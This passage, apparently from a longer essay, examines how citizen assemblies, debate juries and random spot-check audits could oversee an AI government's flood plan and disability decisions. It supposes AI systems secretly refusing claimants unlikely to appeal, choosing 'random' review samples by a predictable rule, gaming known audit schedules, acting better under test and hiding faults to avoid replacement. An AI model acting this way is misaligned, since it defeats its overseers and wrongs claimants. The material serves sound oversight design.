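*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues) describes the schedule that two panels followed in 2012. Panellists spent Monday learning the procedure and the basics of the measure. On Tuesday, supporters and opponents made their cases and answered each other. Each panel questioned expert witnesses on Wednesday, heard closing presentations and began drafting on Thursday, and finished its statement on Friday.

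The measure's sponsors name two advocates, and the commission that runs the reviews names two opponents. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. The organisers and the advocates draw up a list of possible witnesses, and the panellists choose which ones to hear.

Assemblies do much of their work in small groups. According to Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature on the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, most group sessions began with each member speaking in turn, before open discussion. Panellists cast almost all their votes on touch pads, which reduced the pressure to follow the others.

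The panel then writes its report. *ORS 250.141* in the Oregon Revised Statutes allows separate statements of up to 250 words each for the key findings, the case for the measure and the case against it. A panel can add policy considerations if three quarters of its members agree. The advocates may comment on the drafts, but the panel decides whether to change them.

An assembly that examined an AI government's reasons would need an official reply, unlike Oregon's panels, where the voters decide. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, which has had a permanent system of assemblies since 2019, parliament must discuss recommendations with the assembly members who made them and give reasons for rejecting any. If the flood plan went through a similar procedure, an official would present the rationale, an AI critic would supply objections, and the members would choose which engineers, residents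 and auditors to question. The ministry would then have to answer the assembly's report in public.

### How accurate the panels were

The first panel in 2010 considered Measure 73, which raised minimum prison sentences for repeat sex offenders and required jail for a third drink-driving offence. Its advocates told the panel that every dollar spent on prisons saves four dollars. The three panellists who supported the measure thought about using this figure in their statement, but dropped it because it was unproven and they had also seen an estimate of only $1.03.

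Gastil and Knobloch found no inaccuracies or exaggerations in the statements from either 2010 panel, and traced every claim to the text of the measure or to testimony. Panellists on opposite sides checked each other's drafts, with help from the organisers and the research team, and caught one rather large numerical error. Knobloch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the 2012 panels' statements, in which the only clear fault was one garbled sentence.

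These results are encouraging, but the evaluators weren't fully independent. Gastil had been among the first to propose reviews of this kind, and in 2010 his team helped correct the statements that it later assessed. The test also checked only whether the evidence before the panel supported a claim, so a false claim could pass if all the witnesses relied on the same faulty soil survey.

The panellists found the work difficult. On the Thursday of the 2012 tax review, when drafting began, nine of the 24 said they had at least occasionally felt pressure to agree with something they weren't sure about. In 2010, the lead advocate for Measure 73 repeatedly told panellists that sentencing was too complex for people without extensive training, which some took as disrespect. An AI government's defenders could say the same with more justification, and an assembly would need moderators who insist on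 an explanation anyway.

### What voters learned

The statements are mainly for people who did not take part. Warren and Gastil point out in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that even the most attentive citizens have to trust others on most public decisions, and that institutions often give them little help in choosing whom to trust. A panel of fellow citizens could provide some of that help.

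The largest test, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), pooled survey experiments on thirteen reviews in five US states between 2010 and 2018. Some of the 10,872 participants read a panel's statement, and both they and those who had not read it judged factual claims about the measure under review, with 82 claims in all. About 60 percent of those who read the statement picked the right answer, compared with 44 percent of those who did not, although the paper elsewhere puts the increase at about 10 points. Voters who read only the panel's statement did about 6 points better than those who read only the official guide.

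Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) reanalysed the data in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* and found similar gains across many groups of voters, but slightly smaller ones for ethnic minorities and some income brackets.

The effect varied across claims. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyse separately, 33 showed a significant improvement and three showed significant harm. After a correction for testing many claims at once, 21 improvements remained and none of the harms did. The 2010 review of Measure 73 was the only one with no overall gain. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) had reported that the statement from this review did influence voters' knowledge of the issue, so the result may depend on the method of analysis.

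"Knowledge" also needs careful interpretation here. One claim about Measure 73 that researchers counted as knowledge was that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect. The Citizens' Initiative Review had published that claim in almost the same words. It may well be true, but criminologists could dispute it. If a panel got such a claim wrong and the researchers agreed with the panel, readers who accepted the mistake would appear to have gained knowledge.

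The statement on Measure 73 strongly affected how people meant to vote. In an online experiment, about two thirds of decided voters in the comparison groups supported the measure, but only 40 percent of those who had read the statement did. Of all the people who read the statement, 45 percent had decided how to vote, compared with 56 percent of people who had read nothing. Being undecided is a reasonable response to learning that a question is harder than it looked.

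Oregon's voters then went against both panels. Measure 73, which the first panel had overwhelmingly opposed, passed with 57 percent of the vote. Voters rejected a medical marijuana measure that a small majority of the second panel had favoured. Only 42 percent of likely voters had heard of the reviews by the last week of the campaign. In 2012, 53 percent of voters read the statement on casinos and 44 percent read the one on taxes.

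People also don't automatically trust a panel because it resembles them. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* reports that voters were, on average, unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Telling voters about the procedure did not raise their trust, and one result suggested that hearing about the balanced partisan testimony lowered it. The panels' statements still improved readers' knowledge, largely regardless of whether they trusted the panel. An AI government therefore shouldn't expect an assembly's approval alone to reassure the public.

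### What an assembly can and cannot verify

An assembly is best placed to judge values and trade-offs. A representative group that has heard from rich and poor districts can say how the public might see the flood plan's ranking if it knew the facts. In the disability system, an assembly could decide what rate of wrongful refusals is tolerable, which auditors need to know.

Members can also check whether officials have answered an objection. Suppose the critic objects that the evacuation forecast ignores people without cars, and the ministry replies that 90 percent of residents own one. Members can notice without training in hydrology that this reply doesn't deal with the other 10 percent. An assembly can keep a list of objections and mark each one as answered, partly answered or avoided.

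Panels need guidance even on values. The evaluators of the 2012 tax panel gave it mostly A grades but a B, its lowest, for examining the values at stake. They recommended training panellists on how values relate to evidence and argument. A week of expert testimony can easily turn into a week about facts, especially since an AI planning system would keep supplying more of them.

An assembly can't verify a technical inference on its own. Members can ask who tested the soil, whether anyone repeated the test and what the critic said about it, but they can't work out from the testimony whether wet clay will hold. The 2012 casino panel handled a similar difficulty well. Its first key finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term impact of private casinos. It then estimated that about 2,000 jobs would be created and added that tribal casinos and small businesses could lose jobs. The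 panel also doesn't judge whether a measure is legal, and Oregon law requires a printed notice of this limit.

Assembly members would also usually be unable to detect pretext on their own. They could question a minister about motives, but they would need auditors to discover that the disability system favours claimants who look likely to appeal. They could then judge whether the administration's explanation was good enough.

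### Two experts and a novice

A technical dispute puts assembly members in a position that the philosopher Alvin Goldman described in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice listens to two supposed experts who disagree, and she doesn't know enough to judge their claims directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
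- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, which includes their qualifications;
- interests or biases that might explain what they say;
- their past record of being right.

All five of Goldman's sources of evidence become harder to use when both experts are AI systems. Goldman thought a novice who doesn't understand the arguments might still learn something from seeing one expert repeatedly answer objections that the other couldn't, but he warned that this may reflect debating skill. Developers can train that skill into an AI system separately from expertise, and Liu and colleagues' detective experiment showed that rhetoric can move people towards the wrong answer. The arguments remain useful mainly when the debaters narrow them down to a step that a layperson can check.

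Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they formed their opinions separately. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he does, so their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI model likewise adds nothing to the opinion of one copy. Models from different companies may be only a little better if they learned from the same data. Agreement among engineers who took their own measurements would be stronger evidence.

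Members can still use assessments by others, such as audit reports and tests, but they then have to trust the auditors. Evidence about interests changes more, because an AI system has no salary or shares. Oregon's casino panel cited the backers' expected profits as a reason to oppose the measure, which is how Goldman says a novice should reason. Špecián (2024) argues in *Machine Advisors* that an AI system's biases at least don't respond to financial and professional loyalties as a human adviser's can. That seems too reassuring when a ministry has trained or chosen the system to defend its plans. Members should ask who supplied each system and what its training rewarded, and they shouldn't expect to detect bias from its manner.

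Track record holds up best as a way for an assembly to judge an AI system. A claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later, as with the prediction of an eclipse. Auditors can also test an AI system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, which no human expert would agree to work through. Such tests would give an assembly a solid basis for trusting or distrusting a disability system, provided that the supplier hasn't since replaced the tested version, but they would help much less with a flood plan.

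When two AI systems disagree about an engineering question, a citizen assembly would judge the dispute better if it had a short, independently prepared account of each system's record and origins, and if its rules let it report the dispute as unresolved. It shouldn't settle the dispute by choosing the more convincing system.

### When a majority is wiser than its members

Some disputes will still need a verdict, and a group may judge them better than one person. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that a question has a right answer and that each voter independently has the same probability of choosing it. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be right.

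If an assembly has 25 members who are each right 60 percent of the time, on average 15 of them vote correctly. A majority needs only 13, so the assembly can have somewhat bad luck and still be right. Its majority is right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 members the figure rises to about 98 percent. If members are right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15 percent of the time, less often than a single member chosen at random.

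Condorcet's jury theorem is the main reason to put AI debates before juries. If a single judge makes systematic errors, the debaters can steer the argument towards her blind spots. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes "debate-by-jury", with several human judges, as a partial remedy. A trick that works on a juror who misunderstands percentages may fail on one who distrusts engineers. Voudouris warns that juries help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. When jurors share a bias, voting can amplify it.

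Suppose that on most questions each of 25 jurors is right 70 percent of the time, but on one question in five they share a blind spot and are each right only 20 percent of the time. Each juror is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right on about 79 percent of questions, compared with 85 percent if the jurors were independent and equally accurate overall. Enlarging the jury can't raise the figure above 80 percent. On the blind-spot questions, the majority would be right less than once in 2,000 times, far less often than a single juror, so a debater who could steer every dispute into that area would almost never lose.

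Jurors may, for example, underestimate the long-term risk of a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26 percent. If most jurors make this mistake, the planning system can win by focusing the argument on the yearly figure. Organisers could test for such mistakes by giving several juries practice disputes with known answers. If the juries keep making the same mistake, a majority vote shouldn't decide disputes of that kind.

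Voudouris's proposal still needs testing with real juries, and the gain may be modest, since the panels that Carro and colleagues tested improved mostly because their members had read a debate. Members who deliberate also stop judging independently, and they may correct one another's mistakes or spread them. Organisers could hold secret votes before and after the discussion and publish both results. If 14 of 25 members agree with the critic before the discussion and 24 agree afterwards, readers of the report should know what changed their minds.

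A value judgment may have no right answer for a majority to find, but the size of the group still matters because a small panel is more likely to misrepresent the public. Suppose 55 percent of the public would reject the flood plan's ranking after hearing all the evidence. A purely random panel of 25 would still accept it about 31 percent of the time by chance, and a panel of 151 would do so about 11 percent of the time. Oregon's panels are small enough for this to matter, so a narrow vote should count for little. The case for a large assembly is therefore strongest on value judgments, which are the questions assemblies are best suited to answer.

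### Who sets the question

A government can control an assembly by deciding what it may discuss, even without interfering in its vote. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticises AI companies for excluding important questions from their public consultations and treating the results as advice. Claudia Chwalisz, whose speech the article reports, asked whether deliberation that an organisation commissions about itself can ever be real oversight. The same doubt would apply to a ministry that consulted an assembly only on minor details, such as what colour to paint the embankments.

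Oregon's reviews have some safeguards. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes a commission of eleven that chooses which measures to review. Six members are former panellists and two are former moderators. The commission can't take money from for-profit companies, unions or political action committees. Moderators and panellists evaluate the procedure afterwards, and *ORS 250.143* in the Oregon Revised Statutes requires the commission to publish their evaluations.

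Rules can silence a panel even when nobody intends them to. By the end of its week, a large majority of the Measure 73 panel wanted to tell voters that the measure improperly combined two separate issues, sex offences and drink-driving. The organisers told them that the section they had in mind could contain only neutral statements, and the published text omitted the point. An assembly examining an AI government should have a page where it can write whatever it likes. It should also be able to call witnesses who are not on anyone's list and take up any objection that the critic raised and the ministry ignored.

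### AI briefings and AI mediators

Control of the briefing is harder to prevent if an AI system writes it. Members can't read the flood plan's whole rationale, so somebody has to summarise it. Špecián argues that AI advisers could help assemblies a good deal by explaining technical terms in ordinary language, combining knowledge from several fields and answering every member's questions at any hour. He worries less about invented facts than about values, because an adviser must decide what to put first and what to leave out, and those choices may impose its own priorities.

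Špecián's remedies include deliberation, majority voting and AI advisers that debate one another and write dissenting opinions. Voting is a weak remedy here because it protects members if advisers mislead them in different ways, but not if a single adviser misleads everyone in the same way, as Voudouris's warning implies. Dissenting advisers are more promising, especially if the critic writes its own summary and members receive the two summaries in random order. Neither adviser should come from the supplier of the planning system.

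AI systems can also mediate the discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one that should do best in a vote. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The researchers also tested the system with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. In 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI software for the simpler task of sorting and summarising ideas from nearly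 8,000 residents.

A mediator of this kind could save an assembly days of drafting, but it searches for wording that members will endorse without checking whether that wording is true. An assembly testing official reasons may need to end in disagreement, with eight members insisting on an objection that the other seventeen find annoying. A compromise could hide that objection. Because the system predicts which wording each member will accept, a ministry could also use it to find the mildest criticism the group would settle for.

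Organisers could reduce this danger by publishing members' original opinions beside the final statement and giving any minority the right to write its own statement. They could also have half of the small groups work with a human mediator. If the groups with the AI mediator were consistently more favourable to the ministry, somebody should find out why, though with only a few groups the difference could be due to chance.

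### Cost and neglect

Citizen assemblies take far too much time to review individual decisions. If panels of 24 people spent an hour on each of the million disability claims, they would need 24 million hours a year, or about 12,500 full-time workers. About 260 full-time officials could reread the same claims. An assembly makes sense for the flood plan, or for the rules and error rates of the whole disability system.

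Even a few panels can be hard to sustain. Oregon set up its commission by law but left it to rely on private donations. Under *ORS 250.149* in the Oregon Revised Statutes, the commission cannot convene panels for an election if it lacks the money four months beforehand. In 2026 it had nothing to review in any case, because for the first time since 1966 no citizens' initiative reached the ballot, as Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?*. An AI government's assembly would need a fixed trigger, such as any plan above a certain cost, and a guaranteed budget. Otherwise the government could avoid scrutiny by letting the assembly's funding run out.

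Governments can also let an assembly finish its work and then ignore it. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 immediately, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals.

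That last meeting is worth copying. A law could require the ministry to answer each objection by a set date and then bring the members back to judge the answers. Ministers should remain free to reject an assembly's advice, since 25 people chosen by lottery have no mandate to move an embankment. An AI system can write a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, so a long reply would not show that anyone had considered the point. The ministry should therefore have to name the part of the plan it changed, or the evidence that persuaded it to change nothing.

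## Spot-checking a random sample of decisions

A citizen assembly can't review a million disability claims one by one, but a few officials can learn a good deal about all of them by examining 1,000 drawn at random. The officials decide those cases carefully themselves, count how often the AI system got them wrong, and then check the reasons it gave, none of which requires them to understand how the system reasons.

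### From the sealed list to the published result

A sound spot-check of the disability system would have six steps:

1. The ministry seals the record of every claim decided that month, including the decision, the letter, the evidence in the file and the version of the AI system. After that it can't alter anything without leaving a trace.
2. A public random draw picks the sample.
3. Reviewers decide each sampled claim from the evidence, without seeing the system's decision or letter.
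4. They compare their decisions with the system's, and a second reviewer examines any case where the two differ. They also open all the letters, including those that reached the right outcome, and check the stated reasons against the file and outside evidence such as a clinic's records.
5. The audit office publishes how many decisions and how many reasons were wrong.
6. The ministry corrects the faulty decisions. If the error rate is above a limit set in advance, it must also do something about the claims that nobody sampled.

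The sample should include awards as well as refusals. If the system secretly turns down people who are unlikely to appeal, a blind reviewer might agree with every refusal, because the gaps in the medical evidence are real. Reviewers can detect the cheating only by comparing those refusals with awards to people whose evidence had the same gaps.

The ministry has to commit to a fixed set of records before the sample is drawn. If it already knew which 1,000 files the reviewers would open, it could have its best officials rewrite them. If it made the draw in private, it could keep drawing until it got a sample it liked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents both. The data holder, here the ministry, computes a hash of each item, which is a short string of characters derived from the item's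 contents. Changing one comma in a refusal letter would change its hash completely, but nobody can reconstruct the letter from the hash. The ministry registers the whole list of hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a "randomness beacon" run by a network of organisations publishes a number that nobody could have predicted, and a fixed formula turns this number into a list of items to reveal. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The hashes take up about 67 bytes per item, so the list for a million claims would take up about 67 megabytes.

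A data holder could still seal several slightly different versions of the same list and publish only the most favorable draw. For a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the holder escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one draw and 88 percent of the time with the best of five. Their protocol therefore gives each audit a name in advance, and the servers accept only one list under that name. If the holder fails to produce a selected item, auditors should count it as a fault, because otherwise a ministry could hide embarrassing files by losing them.

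The protocol can't show that the list was complete. If the disability system discourages people from applying, or leaves awkward claims undecided for years, no sample of its decisions will include those people or claims. When someone applies, the ministry could give her a receipt that she could use to check that her claim is on the sealed list. Auditors would also have to look for people who never got a receipt.

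### Why the AI system must not pick the sample

An AI administration might find it convenient to let the AI system choose which cases humans review. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (October 2026) by telling four AI models to send about 1 percent of customer requests to a human reviewer, choosing at random and regardless of content. Each request was identified by a long random number.

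In one test of 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected 17, or 1.7 percent, for review. All 17 were among the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range. An inspector who looked only at the selection rate would probably have been satisfied, but anyone who knew this rule and could influence the identifiers could have avoided review completely. In an earlier batch of the same size, the other three models selected four, two and none, when they should have selected about ten. When the researchers told the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, the models selected nothing.

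The models did much better when the researchers attached a random number to each request. Each of the four then followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. But only six of the numbers required a review, too few to show that the models would reliably pick out rare cases. A ministry has no reason to use a model for this, since a few lines of ordinary code can turn a public random number into a sample.

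The result from Ezaki and colleagues is worrying because a model can follow a predictable rule while reporting, perhaps sincerely, that it chose at random. They did not test models that were trying to avoid scrutiny. If the disability system also assigned the claim numbers, it could use that rule to keep its faulty decisions out of the sample.

### How much a sample can reveal

Let p be the share of decisions that are faulty and m the number of decisions in the sample. Each draw misses the faulty ones with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^m. (This treats the draws as independent, which is very nearly true when the sample is a small part of the whole.)

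| Faulty decisions per million | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 | Sample of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty decision if 3,000 in a million are faulty, but slightly less than a 10 percent chance if 100 in a million are. So if reviewers find no faults in 1,000 cases, the public can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3,000 people in a million got a wrong decision. That is useful to know about a benefits system, but many people could still have been wronged.

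When reviewers find faults, they can estimate the total. If 20 of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the best estimate for the whole year is 20,000 wrong decisions, and the true figure probably lies between about 12,000 and 31,000. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a country with ten million claims would need hardly more than 1,000 reviews to estimate its error rate equally well.

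Spot-checks therefore need few officials. If every blind review took a full working day, including a new medical examination, about four officials could handle 1,000 cases a year. Spending half an hour rereading every claim would take 260 officials. But catching faults that affect only 100 people in a million would take a sample of about 30,000 cases and around 125 officials.

### What an AI system could lose

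Spot-checks can also deter faults if whoever is responsible has something to lose. Suppose someone gains G from an undetected fault and loses R if caught, and auditors check each decision with probability q. A fault is then worth (1 − q)G − qR on average, which is zero or less when q is at least G/(G + R). Karamuk and colleagues point out that at an audit rate of 10 percent, the loss must be at least nine times the gain. Checking 1,000 claims in a million is a rate of 0.1 percent, so the loss would have to be at least 999 times the gain.

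A large scheme is much easier to deter than a single fault. If the ministry wrongly refused 3,000 people to save money, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If the ministry had to repay all the savings when caught, an additional fine of about a twentieth of that amount would make the scheme unprofitable. However, one wrongful refusal in a sample looks like an honest mistake, so the threat would work only if auditors who found one looked for others like it.

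It is less clear what the AI system itself could lose. It has no salary or career, and it can't go to prison. The formula applies fairly directly during training if developers reward the system for decisions that save money and penalise it for faults that reviewers find. Training pushes a system towards whatever is rewarded more on average, so if the audit rate is below G/(G + R), the developers will be teaching it to cheat. After training, a penalty affects the system's behaviour only if the system anticipates the penalty and acts to avoid it. A system that wanted to avoid replacement might behave well if threatened with it, but it would also have a reason to hide its faults.

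It seems safer to aim the penalties at people and organisations. The supplier can lose its contract and the minister can lose the savings. The AI system can also lose its authority to decide certain cases, whether or not penalties influence its behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes similar penalties for AI companies. Auditors would pick a piece of research done largely by AI and ask the responsible staff to explain it without AI help. If the staff couldn't, that work would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. A benefits law could similarly send all refusals of one type back to human officials and reopen the earlier ones if the error rate passed a limit.

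### Road audits and municipal lotteries

The best evidence that audits deter misconduct comes from local government. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects, but a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction that theirs would definitely be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the real cost with what each village said it had spent.

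The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20 percent was still missing in villages that knew they would be audited. The auditors mostly found faulty procedure, which rarely proved theft. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so one kind of corruption may have partly replaced another. This experiment tested an audit that everyone knew was coming, and a lottery with low odds might deter people less.

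Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to inspect a random selection of federally funded projects. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a municipality's chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3 percent. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. Past audits reduced later corruption by 8 percent but did not reduce mismanagement. They also made legal action 20 percent more likely, and in the paper's model, fear of legal consequences explained most of the reduction in corruption.

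*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) tested the effect of raising the odds of an audit. The Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk from about 5 to about 25 percent. Under the deterrence formula, that increase lowers the loss needed to make cheating unprofitable from 19 times the gain to three times. The share of procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. But the quality of health care, where patients reported missing doctors and clinics closed during opening hours, did not improve.

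Zamboni and Litschig give two likely reasons for the difference. Officials who rig a purchase can go to prison, while health workers risk at most their jobs. Purchases also leave documents at every step, whereas a clinic's staff can deny that it was closed. Disability decisions contain some faults that auditors can prove, such as a letter citing a walking test that never took place, and others that the system's supplier can dispute indefinitely, case by case, such as consistently giving too little weight to pain. More spot-checks may do very little about the second kind.

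### The review that changed nothing

The closest precedent for spot-checking an AI government's disability decisions is a US review program that failed. The Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on appeals from veterans, most of them about disability payments. For years it sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions to a team of staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection as a natural experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board, or on how often that court sent the case back.

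One reason is that the reviewers applied a very forgiving standard. The Board reported to Congress that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court sent back almost three quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). The Board had designed its own measure of accuracy, and its funding depended partly on its performance figures. A strict review would have corrected more errors but made the Board look worse. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which Ames, the programme's former head, wrote with Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

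Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found much the same years later. GAO's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023) reports that reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable". Judges were free to ignore the resulting memos, and nobody recorded whether the judges corrected anything. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and no one checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

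For 2022, the Board reported 91.9 percent accuracy for cases under its newer procedure. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it. Both figures could be right, because veterans and their lawyers tend to appeal the weakest decisions. But the Board's failure to explain its findings adequately made up about three quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back. A check on justifications should catch such failures, but a reviewer can easily call them debatable.

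An AI administration could repeat these mistakes with better statistics. The remedies are fairly simple, though a ministry may not like them. An outside body should define what counts as a fault and publish the error rate. Reviewers should decide each case without seeing the original decision, because someone who starts from a finished opinion and looks for undebatable mistakes will approve many doubtful decisions. They should also track what happens to each fault they report. If courts keep overturning decisions that reviewers approved, someone should re-examine the standard the reviewers use.

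### Combining random checks with suspicion

Random samples are good for measuring a problem but inefficient for finding the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, separate from the one on Gujarat's pollution auditors, that doubled the inspection rate at some Indian factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the study's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

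*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random spot-checks with review of low-confidence decisions. An AI system gives each decision a confidence score. A human reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. Each error found in a spot-check raises the threshold, so more decisions go to a human. Each error found among the low-scoring decisions lowers the threshold slightly.

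Suppose officials accept that 10 percent of errors will escape review, and they spot-check 2 percent of the confident decisions. Each error found in a spot-check then represents about 50 errors among the confident decisions, so it raises the threshold 440 times as far as an error in a low-scoring case lowers it. This works even if the confidence scores are misleading. If the disability system gives high confidence scores to its wrongful refusals, spot-checks will raise the threshold until humans review most of its decisions. The ministry loses its savings, but the proportion of missed errors stays near the target.

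The guarantee weakens when errors are rare. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors missed differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n on average, where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the number of errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.02, the difference is less than one percentage point if the system makes 20,000 errors. If it makes only 100, the limit is 150 percentage points, which is useless because a share can't be off by more than 100. Missing 10 percent of 20,000 errors still leaves 2,000 people with the wrong decision.

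### Systems that learn what auditors check

A ministry or an AI system that faces the same audit every year can adapt to it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated organisations that report a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. One type knew which rounds the auditor would check, so it reported the truth in those rounds and exaggerated by five percentage points in the others. The auditor never saw a discrepancy. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept the choice private, it detected the exaggeration.

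Another type of simulated organisation cut the evidence behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100 when its results were poor. If the true rate is around 40 percent, chance can easily move the result by 10 percentage points in a sample of 100, but only by about three in a sample of 1,000. An exaggeration of five points is therefore easier to hide in the smaller sample. Auditors can prevent this by insisting on a minimum sample size. The simulations were simple and used invented data, so they show that these tricks are possible but not how often real organisations use them.

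Brazil's lottery has a similar weakness, because a mayor whose municipality has just been audited knows it is exempt from the next several draws. A spot-check of disability decisions can avoid this by keeping every month and every office eligible in every draw. AI models can behave better when they detect a test, so it also helps to seal the record before drawing the sample. The system has then made all its decisions before anyone knows which ones will be checked.

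Auditors can also discourage good reasoning by accident. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that Chilean auditors made more than twice as many checks on public auctions as on comparable contracts awarded directly. The auditors therefore found about twice as many violations in auctions, and agencies used auctions less after audits. If reviewers counted every mistake in a refusal letter, they could find more mistakes in a detailed letter with ten reasons than in a vague one with two. The disability system, or the officials who configure it, would soon make the letters vague. Reviewers should therefore count a missing reason as a fault too.

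### Proofs that a few random bits can check

A random sample of steps from a long argument, such as the flood plan's, will almost certainly miss a single fatal error. Cross-examination solves this by having a critic point to the faulty step. Computer scientists have also found a method that needs no critic, called a probabilistically checkable proof. The author of the argument rewrites it in a highly redundant form, so that an error in one place shows up almost everywhere.

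The method relies on a fact about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and in general two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Suppose the planning system finds a polynomial of degree below one million that passes through the results of all its million steps, then lists the polynomial's values at 100 million points. If one result changes, the polynomial changes too, and the old and new versions agree at fewer than a million of those points, so at least 99 percent of the list is different. The checker has no correct list for comparison, so she needs further random tests to confirm that the values come from such a polynomial and that the steps follow from one another.

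In 1992 computer scientists proved that every formal proof can be rewritten, without becoming enormously longer, so that a checker can test it by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits she needs doesn't grow with the length of the proof. She always accepts a correct proof. If the statement is false, she rejects any supposed proof of it at least half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent checks is below one in a million.

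This method would work well for checking a government if governments reasoned in formal proofs. It could cover the parts of the flood plan that are pure calculation. But like cross-examination, it doesn't check the starting facts, and nobody knows how to derive "most residents will obey an evacuation order" from other statements by fixed rules. Related techniques can prove that a particular program produced a particular output. For the disability system, they could show that a given letter came from the approved model and not from another that the ministry had secretly swapped in. Karamuk and colleagues note that such proofs require far more resources than sampling. The proofs also wouldn't show that anything in the letter was true.

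### Rare disasters and unrecognised errors

A random sample will usually miss rare faults, even when they are serious. Suppose the government refuses a million claims a year, and one refusal in 100,000 leaves a claimant without care that keeps her alive. A sample of 1,000 refusals would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of those ten cases. If officials can tell in advance which decisions could do such harm, they should review all of them and sample the rest. To find harms that nobody anticipated, they will have to rely on appeals, complaints and hospital reports, which usually arrive after the harm is done.

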